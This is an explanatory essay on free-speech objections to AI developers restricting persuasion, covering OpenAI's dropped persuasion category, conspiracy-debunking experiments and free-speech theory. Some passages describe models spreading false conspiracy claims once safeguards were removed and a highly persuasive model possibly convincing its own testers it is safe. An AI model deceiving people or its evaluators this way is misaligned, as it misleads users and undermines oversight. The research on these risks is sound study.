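# Free-speech and viewpoint-neutrality objections to AI developers policing persuasion

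## How persuasion entered AI safety frameworks and partly left them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write speeches, advertisements, arguments and personal appeals on any subject at almost no cost. Developers have disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier policies, about whether to class this ability as a severe danger, alongside help with biological weapons. Persuasion means any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, by fair means or unfair, so it includes most of politics and all of advertising. A developer that restricts it faces objections based on people's freedom to argue for what they believe and on viewpoint neutrality, the principle that whoever makes the rules should treat opinions on a question alike, whichever side they take. Both ideas are much older than AI. Much of the dispute concerns a kind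 of company document called a frontier safety framework, and in particular the persuasion category that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added to its framework in December 2023 and removed sixteen months later.

### Frameworks and thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that version set out the protections required at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. These commitments were voluntary, but lawmakers in California, New York and the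 European Union have since built on them. California has required frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of the framework it wrote for that law.

A framework is built around capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and account bans. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold at the point where a model gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done with 2021 tools. This extra ability is usually called uplift. Before a release, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. An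 internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

All of this assumes that someone can describe a dangerous ability in advance and then measure it, an assumption that persuasion was bound to fit poorly.

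### OpenAI's persuasion category of 2023

In the first version of its framework, labelled "Beta", OpenAI (2023) tracked four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. The persuasion category covered both fixed text and live conversation. OpenAI also used this category for its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

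OpenAI's reasoning was largely economic. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. A model can produce persuasion up to its own level of skill for almost nothing, so OpenAI graded models by the quality of the human persuasion they could match cheaply.

| Level | What the model's content can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
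|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a poor article | Such articles are everywhere already and have little effect |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as ordinary human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a huge, cheap, fairly skilled workforce, useful for slanted journalism, voter-turnout drives and common scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
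| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A superhuman threat, usable for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and did not explain what a "country-wide change agent" is, a phrase that would fit a civil-rights leader as well as a demagogue. The first three levels also fail to separate the two, because they measure only how well the content works. A model that changed minds with accurate, well-sourced reasons would get the same rating as an equally persuasive one that lied, and the Medium level lists voter-turnout drives alongside scams. Only the Critical level contains anything like a test of wrongdoing, in its reference to a person's natural interest, but it leaves open who decides what that interest is.

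OpenAI planned to score each model twice, first without safeguards, using versions tuned to be as dangerous as possible, and then with safeguards in place. It could release a model only if the second score was Medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that score was High or below, except to make it safer. A High score on the first test also required the company to tighten its security against theft of the model.

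Under these rules, if a model was as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, OpenAI would have had to reduce its measured persuasiveness to that of an ordinary op-ed before releasing it. The alternative, which the company mentioned, was to restrict the model to trusted parties. Either way, OpenAI would have been in the odd position of deciding how persuasive a model the public could use, and perhaps which customers could have a more persuasive one.

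### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It dropped the Low and Medium levels, kept High and Critical, and tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also added a second tier of "research categories" for abilities that did not qualify for tracking but deserved more study, and moved nuclear and radiological threats there. Persuasion was in neither tier, and OpenAI wrote in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, for Fortune, that OpenAI would therefore stop assessing models for these risks before releasing them.

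Parts of the old category survived in the definitions of two research categories, though neither has much to do with voters. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering, and "undermining safeguards" includes deception by a model of the people overseeing it.

The new version came with five criteria, all of which a risk must meet before OpenAI will track it:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
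- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

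OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they fail. Severity is probably the most natural reading, since the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, and a manipulated election may kill no one and do damage that is hard to measure in dollars. But OpenAI could also have meant measurability or the fifth criterion, and critics and defenders of the change have each picked a different one.

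Another of the company's reasons was that many of the challenges around AI persuasion need systemic or societal solutions. It then listed what it was doing instead. It prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views and restricted their use for political campaigning and lobbying. It would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being, and keep investigating misuse, including influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. It also cited its work on provenance, meaning records of where a piece of content came from. It sat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for such records, and supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

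OpenAI did not give free speech as a reason for the removal. It dropped a laboratory test of persuasiveness and the rule that a bad enough result would block a release. The substitutes, a ban on political manipulation and limits on campaigning, restrict political speech more directly than the test did. This counts against reading the removal as a concession to people who dislike companies policing political argument.

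OpenAI's next framework document did not add a free-speech rationale either. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document meant to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document brought persuasion back under a narrower name, "harmful manipulation", as one of four risk categories. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI set out graded tiers of capability for the other three categories but none for manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. It argued that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. That argument is about which method works better and does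 not depend on the value of free speech.

### Google and Anthropic

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category, Google added a threshold for models whose manipulative power someone could misuse to cause severe harm at scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Before Google externally launches a model that reaches such a threshold, it reviews the case that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google's category, like OpenAI's of 2026, concerns manipulation, roughly influence that subverts a person's judgement, whereas OpenAI's 2023 category concerned persuasion as such.

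Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (one for known kinds and one for novel kinds), misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The policy mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do, to its users or to the evidence about its own safety.

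In the policy, Anthropic gives no specific reason for omitting persuasion. Its general explanation is that it wants to keep the document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. That may not fully explain the omission, because Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a model that met OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion could presumably cause the second. The omission looks like a judgement about priorities, which Anthropic has not explained in the case of persuasion.

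Developers address their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its commitments listed harmful manipulation among the risks that its Frontier Compliance Framework assesses. The December 2025 announcement of that framework had mentioned cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but not among the thresholds in its voluntary policy. The most likely explanation for its inclusion is that the law requires it.

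### Reactions to the removal

Most of the experts whose views on persuasion Goldman and Kahn collected were unhappy with OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake while models were growing more persuasive, and wondered whether the company was simply after revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about the timing, because companies' lists of risks don't constrain them if they remove risks just as models begin to approach them.

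On the other side, an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than help with a chemical attack or a hack. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the developers' safety policies closely, agreed with persuasion's removal from the framework in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He was not very worried about models changing people's views, which he took to be OpenAI's focus, and somewhat more worried about manipulation and deception.

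The most developed criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had counted the persuasion category among the best features of the first version and noted that other companies' frameworks lacked one. He accepted that society has to do part of the work and that Medium-level risks belong elsewhere. But he argued that no society could prepare itself for a system able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. The only technical ground he could find for the exclusion was the fifth criterion, which concerns whether a harm is irremediable, and he thought it did not justify leaving persuasion out. The criterion matters because people can get by despite harms they are able to fix later, but he argued that people whom a machine has persuaded may not want to fix anything. He added that a model at the Critical level could even persuade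 its testers that it was below that level.

This is a good argument for watching the top of the scale, and OpenAI doesn't answer it in its published explanation. It is a much weaker argument for a threshold at High, where the model would be doing what gifted politicians and campaigners already do. Mowshowitz, however, thought OpenAI should keep responsibility for that level too. The argument's weight depends on whether real models are close to having such powers.

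The free-speech objection is separate from these arguments. It holds that most persuasion is legitimate advocacy, marketing or debate, so skill at persuasion is not a hazard in the way that skill at making pathogens is. A developer that polices persuasion must decide which attempts to change people's minds are acceptable. Since a few companies supply the models that most people use, those companies would become judges of political speech.

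## The objection step by step, and the comparison with bioweapons

Written out in full, the objection has five premises:

1. Most persuasion is legitimate.
2. A persuasion threshold measures how far a model moves people's beliefs, which does not show whether the influence was legitimate.
3. Safeguards triggered by such a threshold will therefore fall mainly on legitimate speech.
4. Avoiding that means sorting good persuasion from bad, and the developer would do the sorting.
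5. Developers should not hold that power over political speech.

The full argument is reconstructed from parts that different writers have asserted, usually while arguing about something else, and some of them would reject the conclusion. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, come close to claiming that most persuasion is legitimate, since they describe it as central to business and politics and say that democratic elections depend on it. But they wrote the paper to warn that very persuasive AI could contribute to humans losing control of their own future. Goldman and Kahn make the point about measurement in their article on OpenAI's change of policy, where they note that being highly persuasive is not necessarily dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, supply much of the argument that safeguards will affect legitimate users, although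 their subject is the misuse of AI in general.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes closest to the premises about power. It accepts that firms should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons. Beyond such clear cases, it asks who decides which values count as human values, and it complains that AI companies are "seizing a fairly broad mandate to set moral and ethical norms". But Cato doesn't conclude that developers should lack this power. It thinks that companies have every right to build their own views into their products, that dissatisfied users can easily switch models, and that government regulation is the greater threat. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro, in a chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), tested how chatbots handle political questions and concluded that companies' design choices significantly affect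 what the models will write. This is evidence of how much power developers have, but it doesn't settle whether they should have it.

Who should hold this power matters much less if a persuasion threshold would not burden legitimate speech. Whether it would is partly a factual question and partly an arithmetic one.

### Evidence of valuable persuasion

Persuasion is common. Burtell and Woodside put advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, about 0.75% of world GDP, and spending on political advertising before the 2020 US election at more than $14 billion. They also cite *Silent Spring*, which warned of the dangers of the pesticide DDT and contributed to its ban. These examples show that societies tolerate a great deal of persuasion and pay for much of it, but not how much of it is legitimate, since advertising budgets pay for misleading claims as well as honest ones.

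One can also make the premise true by definition. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deception. On that definition nearly all persuasion is legitimate, but a model that does well on a test of belief change may be doing a lot that isn't persuasion. If persuasion includes unfair means, the premise becomes an empirical claim that is hard to check, because anyone counting would first have to define "legitimate". The premise seems plausible for everyday chatbot requests, such as cover letters, sales pages, fundraising appeals and debate speeches.

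*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI persuasion can be valuable. The researchers recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe the theory and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the first of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 60% of the participants to discuss the theory with the model, which had instructions to talk them out of it, and the other 40% to discuss a neutral topic with it. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards everyone rated the same statement again.

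In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group, and 27.4% of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. When the researchers recontacted participants ten days and two months later, the effect had not measurably faded. It also held for theories about fraud in the 2020 US election and about the Covid-19 pandemic, where one might expect people to be especially stubborn. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

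These figures come from the original version of the paper, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since had to correct. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explained that the screening criteria in the paper did not match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The corrected data, posted in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. So the main finding looks solid, though the exact figures may change slightly.

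A large change in belief could still come from flattery or from deference to a machine. To test this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments, with 2,193 people, in which they removed possible causes one at a time. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people without trying to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard conversation.

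In the original experiment, the researchers told participants only that they would talk to a neutral AI system, although the model was meant to change their minds. A strict critic might object to this, but belief still fell by 9.1 points when the researchers disclosed the aim in advance. The groups were too small to rule out modest differences between most of these versions. However, the version without facts clearly failed, which suggests that most of the effect is rational persuasion, meaning honest reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject.

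Later experiments extended the result to beliefs with more political weight. In two experiments with 1,802 people, reported in *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced confidence in claims of election fraud among Republicans who endorsed them. Rand, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, describes an experiment with 1,224 people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A model reduced that belief and improved attitudes to Jews among participants who had started out unfavourable. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports similar success with theories that appeared immediately after two crises, including the assassination of Charlie Kirk, when much less corrective evidence was available.

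All of this shows that very persuasive AI can do good, but because the researchers chose the uses, it doesn't show that most uses of persuasive AI do good.

### What a persuasion score leaves out

Some of the same researchers have also tested whether AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In their first study, with 1,092 participants, they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which they had removed almost all the safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on average, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference in size was not statistically significant.

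A test that recorded only the average change in belief would therefore have scored the model almost the same in both roles. Asking the listeners wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more that was new to them. But when the researchers had another AI system check the claims, it found that 26.5% were false when the model promoted a conspiracy theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one.

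The premise about measurement holds for a pure measure of belief change, which is roughly what OpenAI's 2023 levels graded. Developers could instead measure attempts to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of whether a model will try to persuade a simulated user on harmful topics, whether or not anyone's belief changes. Such a test is relevant to legitimacy, but only because its designers decided in advance which topics were harmful. The developer would still be sorting good persuasion from bad when choosing the topics.

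The premise also proves less than it seems to, because tests of dangerous capabilities generally measure what a model can do, not what people will do with it. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses is useful to vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Biology differs mainly in how developers can describe the outcome they fear. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to help with making a known biological threat, and very few people have a good reason to make one. But a change in public opinion may be a disaster or a long-overdue reform, and people will disagree about which.

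### The arithmetic of blocking

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests for persuasive writing, and 100 of them serve a harmful operation, such as a fraud or a covert propaganda campaign. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. It classifies about 99% of all requests correctly, but about 99% of the requests it flags are legitimate, because harmful requests are so rare that 1% of the legitimate ones far outnumber 95% of the harmful ones.

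If the developer blocks everything the detector flags, let H be the harm that the average blocked harmful request would have done, and V the value of the average legitimate request lost. Blocking does more good than harm only if

95 × H > 9,999 × V

which means that H must be more than about 105 times V. This figure depends heavily on how common misuse is and how often the detector raises a false alarm. The table keeps the 95% catch rate and varies the other two assumptions.

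| Harmful requests per million | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | How many times V the harm H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | about 105 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 11 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 | about 1,050 |

The premise that safeguards fall mainly on legitimate speech is numerically true in every row, but that doesn't settle whether blocking is worthwhile. Refusing 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one blocked is not obviously too many. If a refusal costs the average legitimate user $10 worth of time, blocking is worthwhile when the average harmful request would have done more than about $1,050 of damage. A letter that tricks a pensioner out of their savings would easily exceed that, though one more post from a propaganda campaign that few people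 read probably wouldn't.

The detector in the example may also be more accurate than a real one could be. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models could use public information about a person to write them convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). But they pointed out that "phishing emails are just regular emails". An email about an urgent deadline at work might come from a colleague or a thief, and a model that sees only the request can't tell which. Covert political campaigns present the same problem. An article that a foreign government publishes under an invented name could match, word for word, one that a sincere citizen would write, and no detector that reads only the text could tell them apart.

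There is some evidence that companies' rules have burdened legitimate users. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined six leading AI systems in February 2024 and found that broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech. When they updated the work in April 2025, some models had become more open. They studied general content policies, since no developer had built its refusals around a persuasion score, but their findings suggest that the false-alarm rate is partly the developer's choice.

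### Why the same errors are easier to accept in biology

The same arithmetic applies to bioweapons. If 100 of every million questions about dangerous biology came from would-be attackers, a filter with the same error rates would also flag 9,999 legitimate requests from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. About 99 of every 100 people it stopped would be innocent. Actual attackers are presumably much rarer than that, so the innocent share would be even higher. Critics of persuasion thresholds therefore need to show more than that the safeguards would mostly affect innocent people, unless they also want to give up biology filters, and Cato, for one, does not.

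The difference must lie in H and V. In biology, the possible harm is so large that it can outweigh a very low probability. Suppose that only one blocked request in a million would have led to an attack, and that the attack would have done $100 billion of damage. The average blocked request would have done $100,000 of expected harm. With the same error rates, blocking would do more good than harm as long as the average legitimate biology request was worth less than about $950. These numbers are invented, but it would be hard to find similarly extreme ones for a request to write a political advertisement. A covert campaign that decided an election could do enormous damage, but each request contributes only a little to the campaign, and voters hear many other messages.

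A single legitimate persuasion request may well be worth less than a single legitimate biology request, so the value of what users lose is less clear than critics tend to assume. Someone refused help with a persuasive letter can often write it alone, while a refused technical question might delay a vaccine researcher for days.

The larger loss is collective. A biology filter that wrongly stops some virologists does not affect an election. But if 7,000 of the 9,999 wrongly flagged requests came from one party's supporters and 2,999 from the other's, the filter would itself influence politics, and adding up each user's inconvenience would not capture that effect. The effect seems to deserve more weight than the number of mistakes, and it gives those who raise the objection a reason to treat persuasion differently from biology even when the error rates are the same.

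### Cybersecurity as a counterexample

Critics cannot rest their case on persuasion being dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses, because cybersecurity is dual use too. The skill that lets an intruder find a flaw in a company's software also lets the company find and fix it. OpenAI tracked both areas in 2023 and kept tracking cybersecurity after it dropped persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use", but they don't treat this as a reason to leave it alone. They found that telling a model to use accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds while leaving it roughly as good at debunking them.

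A supporter of the objection can answer that in cybersecurity, the system owner's permission is a fairly uncontroversial way to tell the two uses apart. A professional who tests a bank's defences can show a contract, so a developer can offer more capable tools to people who prove they are defenders. Political persuasion has no equivalent, because nobody owns the electorate or can authorise attempts to change voters' minds. A scheme that gave stronger models only to approved persuaders would look a lot like requiring a licence to campaign.

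This answer works well for politics but badly for fraud. Impersonating a bank to scam people is wrong whatever anyone's politics, and a developer can say so without a theory of legitimate advocacy. The comparison with cybersecurity therefore supports safeguards against some persuasive uses of a model, even if it gives little support to a threshold for persuasion as a whole.

### Monitoring and limits on access

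A threshold can lead to monitoring or restricted access as well as the refusals discussed so far. While the persuasion category was still in force, OpenAI rated its models as Medium and responded with measures including "heightened monitoring and detection", according to the news article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it.

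Monitoring can do much better than blocking in the worked example. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account sends all the harmful ones. On average, the detector flags 95 requests from that account and one from each of the others. If the developer investigates only accounts with twenty or more flags, it will find the operation, and it will almost certainly investigate nobody else as long as the false alarms fall at random. It also won't have refused any legitimate requests.

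But false alarms fall repeatedly on the same people. A detector that mistakes an animal-rights campaign's slogans for coordinated propaganda will keep flagging the same campaigners until their accounts reach twenty flags. A real operation can also stay below the limit by spreading its requests over many accounts. Human reviewers could clear the campaigners, but only by reading their political writing, and that burdens speech if people start to avoid certain subjects because someone might be watching.

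Limits on access vary in the same way. A cap on how many messages one account can generate restricts volume, and most individual speakers would never notice it. A rule that only approved organisations may use the most persuasive model is much harder to defend, for the same reason that the cybersecurity comparison failed. The claim that a persuasion threshold would burden legitimate speech is therefore strong against automatic refusals and selective access, but considerably weaker against monitoring for patterns of fraud or coordination.

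### The highest level of persuasion

OpenAI's old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. No advertiser or politician has had that power, so we can infer little about it from the fact that ordinary persuasion is mostly legitimate. People tolerate campaign speeches and advertisements partly because listeners can and do ignore them. Even in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's first experiment, nearly three-quarters of the people who discussed their conspiracy theory with the model finished at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. A model at the Critical level would leave almost nobody at or above that midpoint.

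If one conversation could turn a guard at a weapons laboratory or an official with access to state secrets, the harm from a single request would be closer to a biological attack's than to a misleading op-ed's. The harm might also be irreversible, as Mowshowitz warned. Burtell and Woodside's fear of losing control of the future also concerns systems far more persuasive than today's.

Simon is more sceptical that such power will arrive soon. He argues that getting people's attention and keeping their views changed are much harder than persuading someone who is already listening. If he is right, a threshold at the Critical level would place almost no burden on legitimate speakers for now, because no model would reach it.

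## Why free speech theory protects persuasion, and whether that covers a machine

The objection treats restrictions on persuasion as worse than restrictions on other risky kinds of help, and philosophers of free speech have tried to explain why they might be. If a shopkeeper sells poison to a customer who has announced a plan to kill someone, most people would blame the shopkeeper for part of the killing. If a pamphleteer argues that tyrants deserve to die, and a reader agrees and kills one, many philosophers think the state should punish the reader but not restrict the pamphlet. In the second case, the harm depended on the reader's own judgement of the argument. The main arguments for treating such harm as special do not all apply equally well when the persuader is a machine.

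### Mill's argument from fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people who suppress an opinion may be wrong about it, and have no authority to settle the question for everyone else. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he wrote. He applied the same argument to suppressing opinions as dangerous, whether or not they are true, because people also disagree about which opinions are dangerous and need open discussion to settle that. The argument also applies to OpenAI's old High level, since voters disagree about which effects on an election would be harmful.

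Mill also saw value in hearing opinions that are plainly false, because people who have to answer them learn why they believe otherwise. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in an extract on The Victorian Web, reads part of Mill's argument as claiming that fallible people have no rational grounds for thinking their opinions true unless others are free to challenge them.

Mill thought only that open argument is a better way to find the truth than an arbiter who suppresses what seems false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains. He did not need to believe that speech is harmless or that truth always wins. He made an exception for speech that leaves no time for an answer. A newspaper may claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

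Mill's defence depends on discussion having good effects, so it is open to the reply that machines change those effects.

### Scanlon's principle and its revision

In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon published a defence of free speech that does not depend on its effects. Godfrey-Smith (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. People who see themselves as autonomous must regard themselves as "sovereign" in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for acting. They can accept a state that sometimes tells them what to do, but they could not also let it restrict what they hear to keep them from believing the wrong things.

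Scanlon concluded that two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on speech. One is the harm of coming to hold a false belief. The other is the harm that people do when the speech contributed only by convincing them that the act was worth doing. The state may still punish the act, and it may restrict the speech for an unrelated reason, such as speakers blocking traffic.

Scanlon wanted the state to be able to stop someone from publishing a recipe for home-made nerve gas, so he worded his principle not to protect speech that gives people the technical means to do harm. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as the difference between affecting someone's reasons, as a threat, a reward or a new tool does, and illuminating them, as an argument does. Applied to AI, a model that explains how to grow a bioweapon pathogen supplies means, while one that argues for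 a war supplies reasons. This gives critics of persuasion thresholds a principled ground for treating the two differently, which the fact that persuasion is dual use would not. The distinction is open to dispute, however, and the same notes raise the question of whether someone who advises a bank robber is really less responsible than the getaway driver.

Scanlon gave up most of this theory within a decade, partly because of deceptive advertising. False advertisements do harm by being believed, and under his principle that kind of harm could not justify restricting expression. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression*, first published in 1978, he looked instead at the interests of participants, audiences and bystanders. He thought governments could police false advertising because it has fairly clear tests of truth and governments have little stake in which firm wins. In political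 and religious disputes, the tests are less clear and governments are much more partisan. An AI company judging arguments about, say, the regulation of AI companies would also lack clear tests of truth and have a stake in the outcome.

Godfrey-Smith, who thinks Scanlon abandoned too much, keeps the idea that making up one's own mind has a special status but drops the demanding account of autonomy behind it. He applies the result to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws. The objection needs some such extension because an AI developer is not a state. But he admits that dropping Scanlon's foundations opens the argument to the reply that autonomy is just one more good to weigh against the harms.

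### Strauss's persuasion principle

Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, found a similar idea in US Supreme Court decisions. Under what he called the persuasion principle, a government may not silence speakers on the ground that they might convince others to act in ways it thinks harmful. Like Scanlon in 1972, he based it on autonomy.

According to the Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech*, much of what the law lets governments punish falls outside this principle. Incitement to immediate lawbreaking doesn't really persuade listeners, because it leaves them no time to deliberate. False statements of fact fall outside the principle because they deceive people, which Strauss distinguished from persuading them. He also allowed the government to override the principle when following it would have bad enough consequences.

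Strauss also saw a bias in the principle, which counts wrongs that governments do to listeners but neglects comparable wrongs by private parties. His criticism implies that an AI company that restricts political argument may wrong its users, and that a private campaign that uses a chatbot to trick voters may wrong them as much as a censor would.

### Lies and other accepted limits

No philosopher in this debate thinks that people may say anything they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of impermissible speech are threatening to kill someone for their money, bribing a guard, falsely accusing a person of child abuse and labelling a dangerous drug as safe. Theories based on autonomy can explain the ban on deception particularly well because, as *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) points out, they tend to support restrictions that protect the autonomy of the people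 a speaker would otherwise deceive. Solum's theory, which builds on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, goes further by limiting freedom of speech to communicative action, which excludes speech used to manipulate, coerce or deceive.

Scanlon's revised view and the persuasion principle both allow restrictions on influence that does not respect the listener's judgement. People disagree about which influence that covers, and even those who agree that a lie is worthless may not want anyone in power to punish it. When the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, it worried that the government could compile a list of subjects on which false statements were crimes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* uses the case to show that distrust of the authorities can be a reason to protect speech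 that has no value of its own.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that if someone could reliably detect bad faith, the state could restrict deliberate lies, because they undermine the trust that makes discussion worth protecting. In practice he rejects the idea, because insincerity in politics is hard to detect and the people judging it often have an interest in the answer. A developer is sometimes better placed to judge. An operator (a business or group that builds a service on a developer's model) normally gives the model written instructions. If the operator tells it to invent a personal history or quote non-existent experts, the developer can establish bad faith by reading the instructions, without deciding whether the operator's cause is good.

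### A user drafting a speech

When one person argues with another, it usually makes little difference whether a theory protects speech for the speaker's sake or the listener's, because both have interests at stake. Speakers have an interest in saying what they think and persuading others, and listeners have an interest in hearing what others say and judging it for themselves. When a model writes the words, one set of interests can be present without the other, so it can matter which one the theory protects.

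Suppose a candidate for the town council asks a model to turn her notes into a speech against a new bypass. She is clearly the speaker, because she chose the message and will deliver it. The model does the same job a human speechwriter would have done. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) regards AI in such a case as the person's instrument, so a government that banned the text for its viewpoint would be restricting her. Her audience loses nothing from the model's involvement, since they can still question her, check her claims and vote for someone else.

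If a developer refuses to help, she can still write the speech herself or try another model, so her interest in getting help is weaker than her interest in being allowed to speak. Her interest in getting help becomes much stronger if the developer refuses her but gives the bypass's supporters free help with their speeches.

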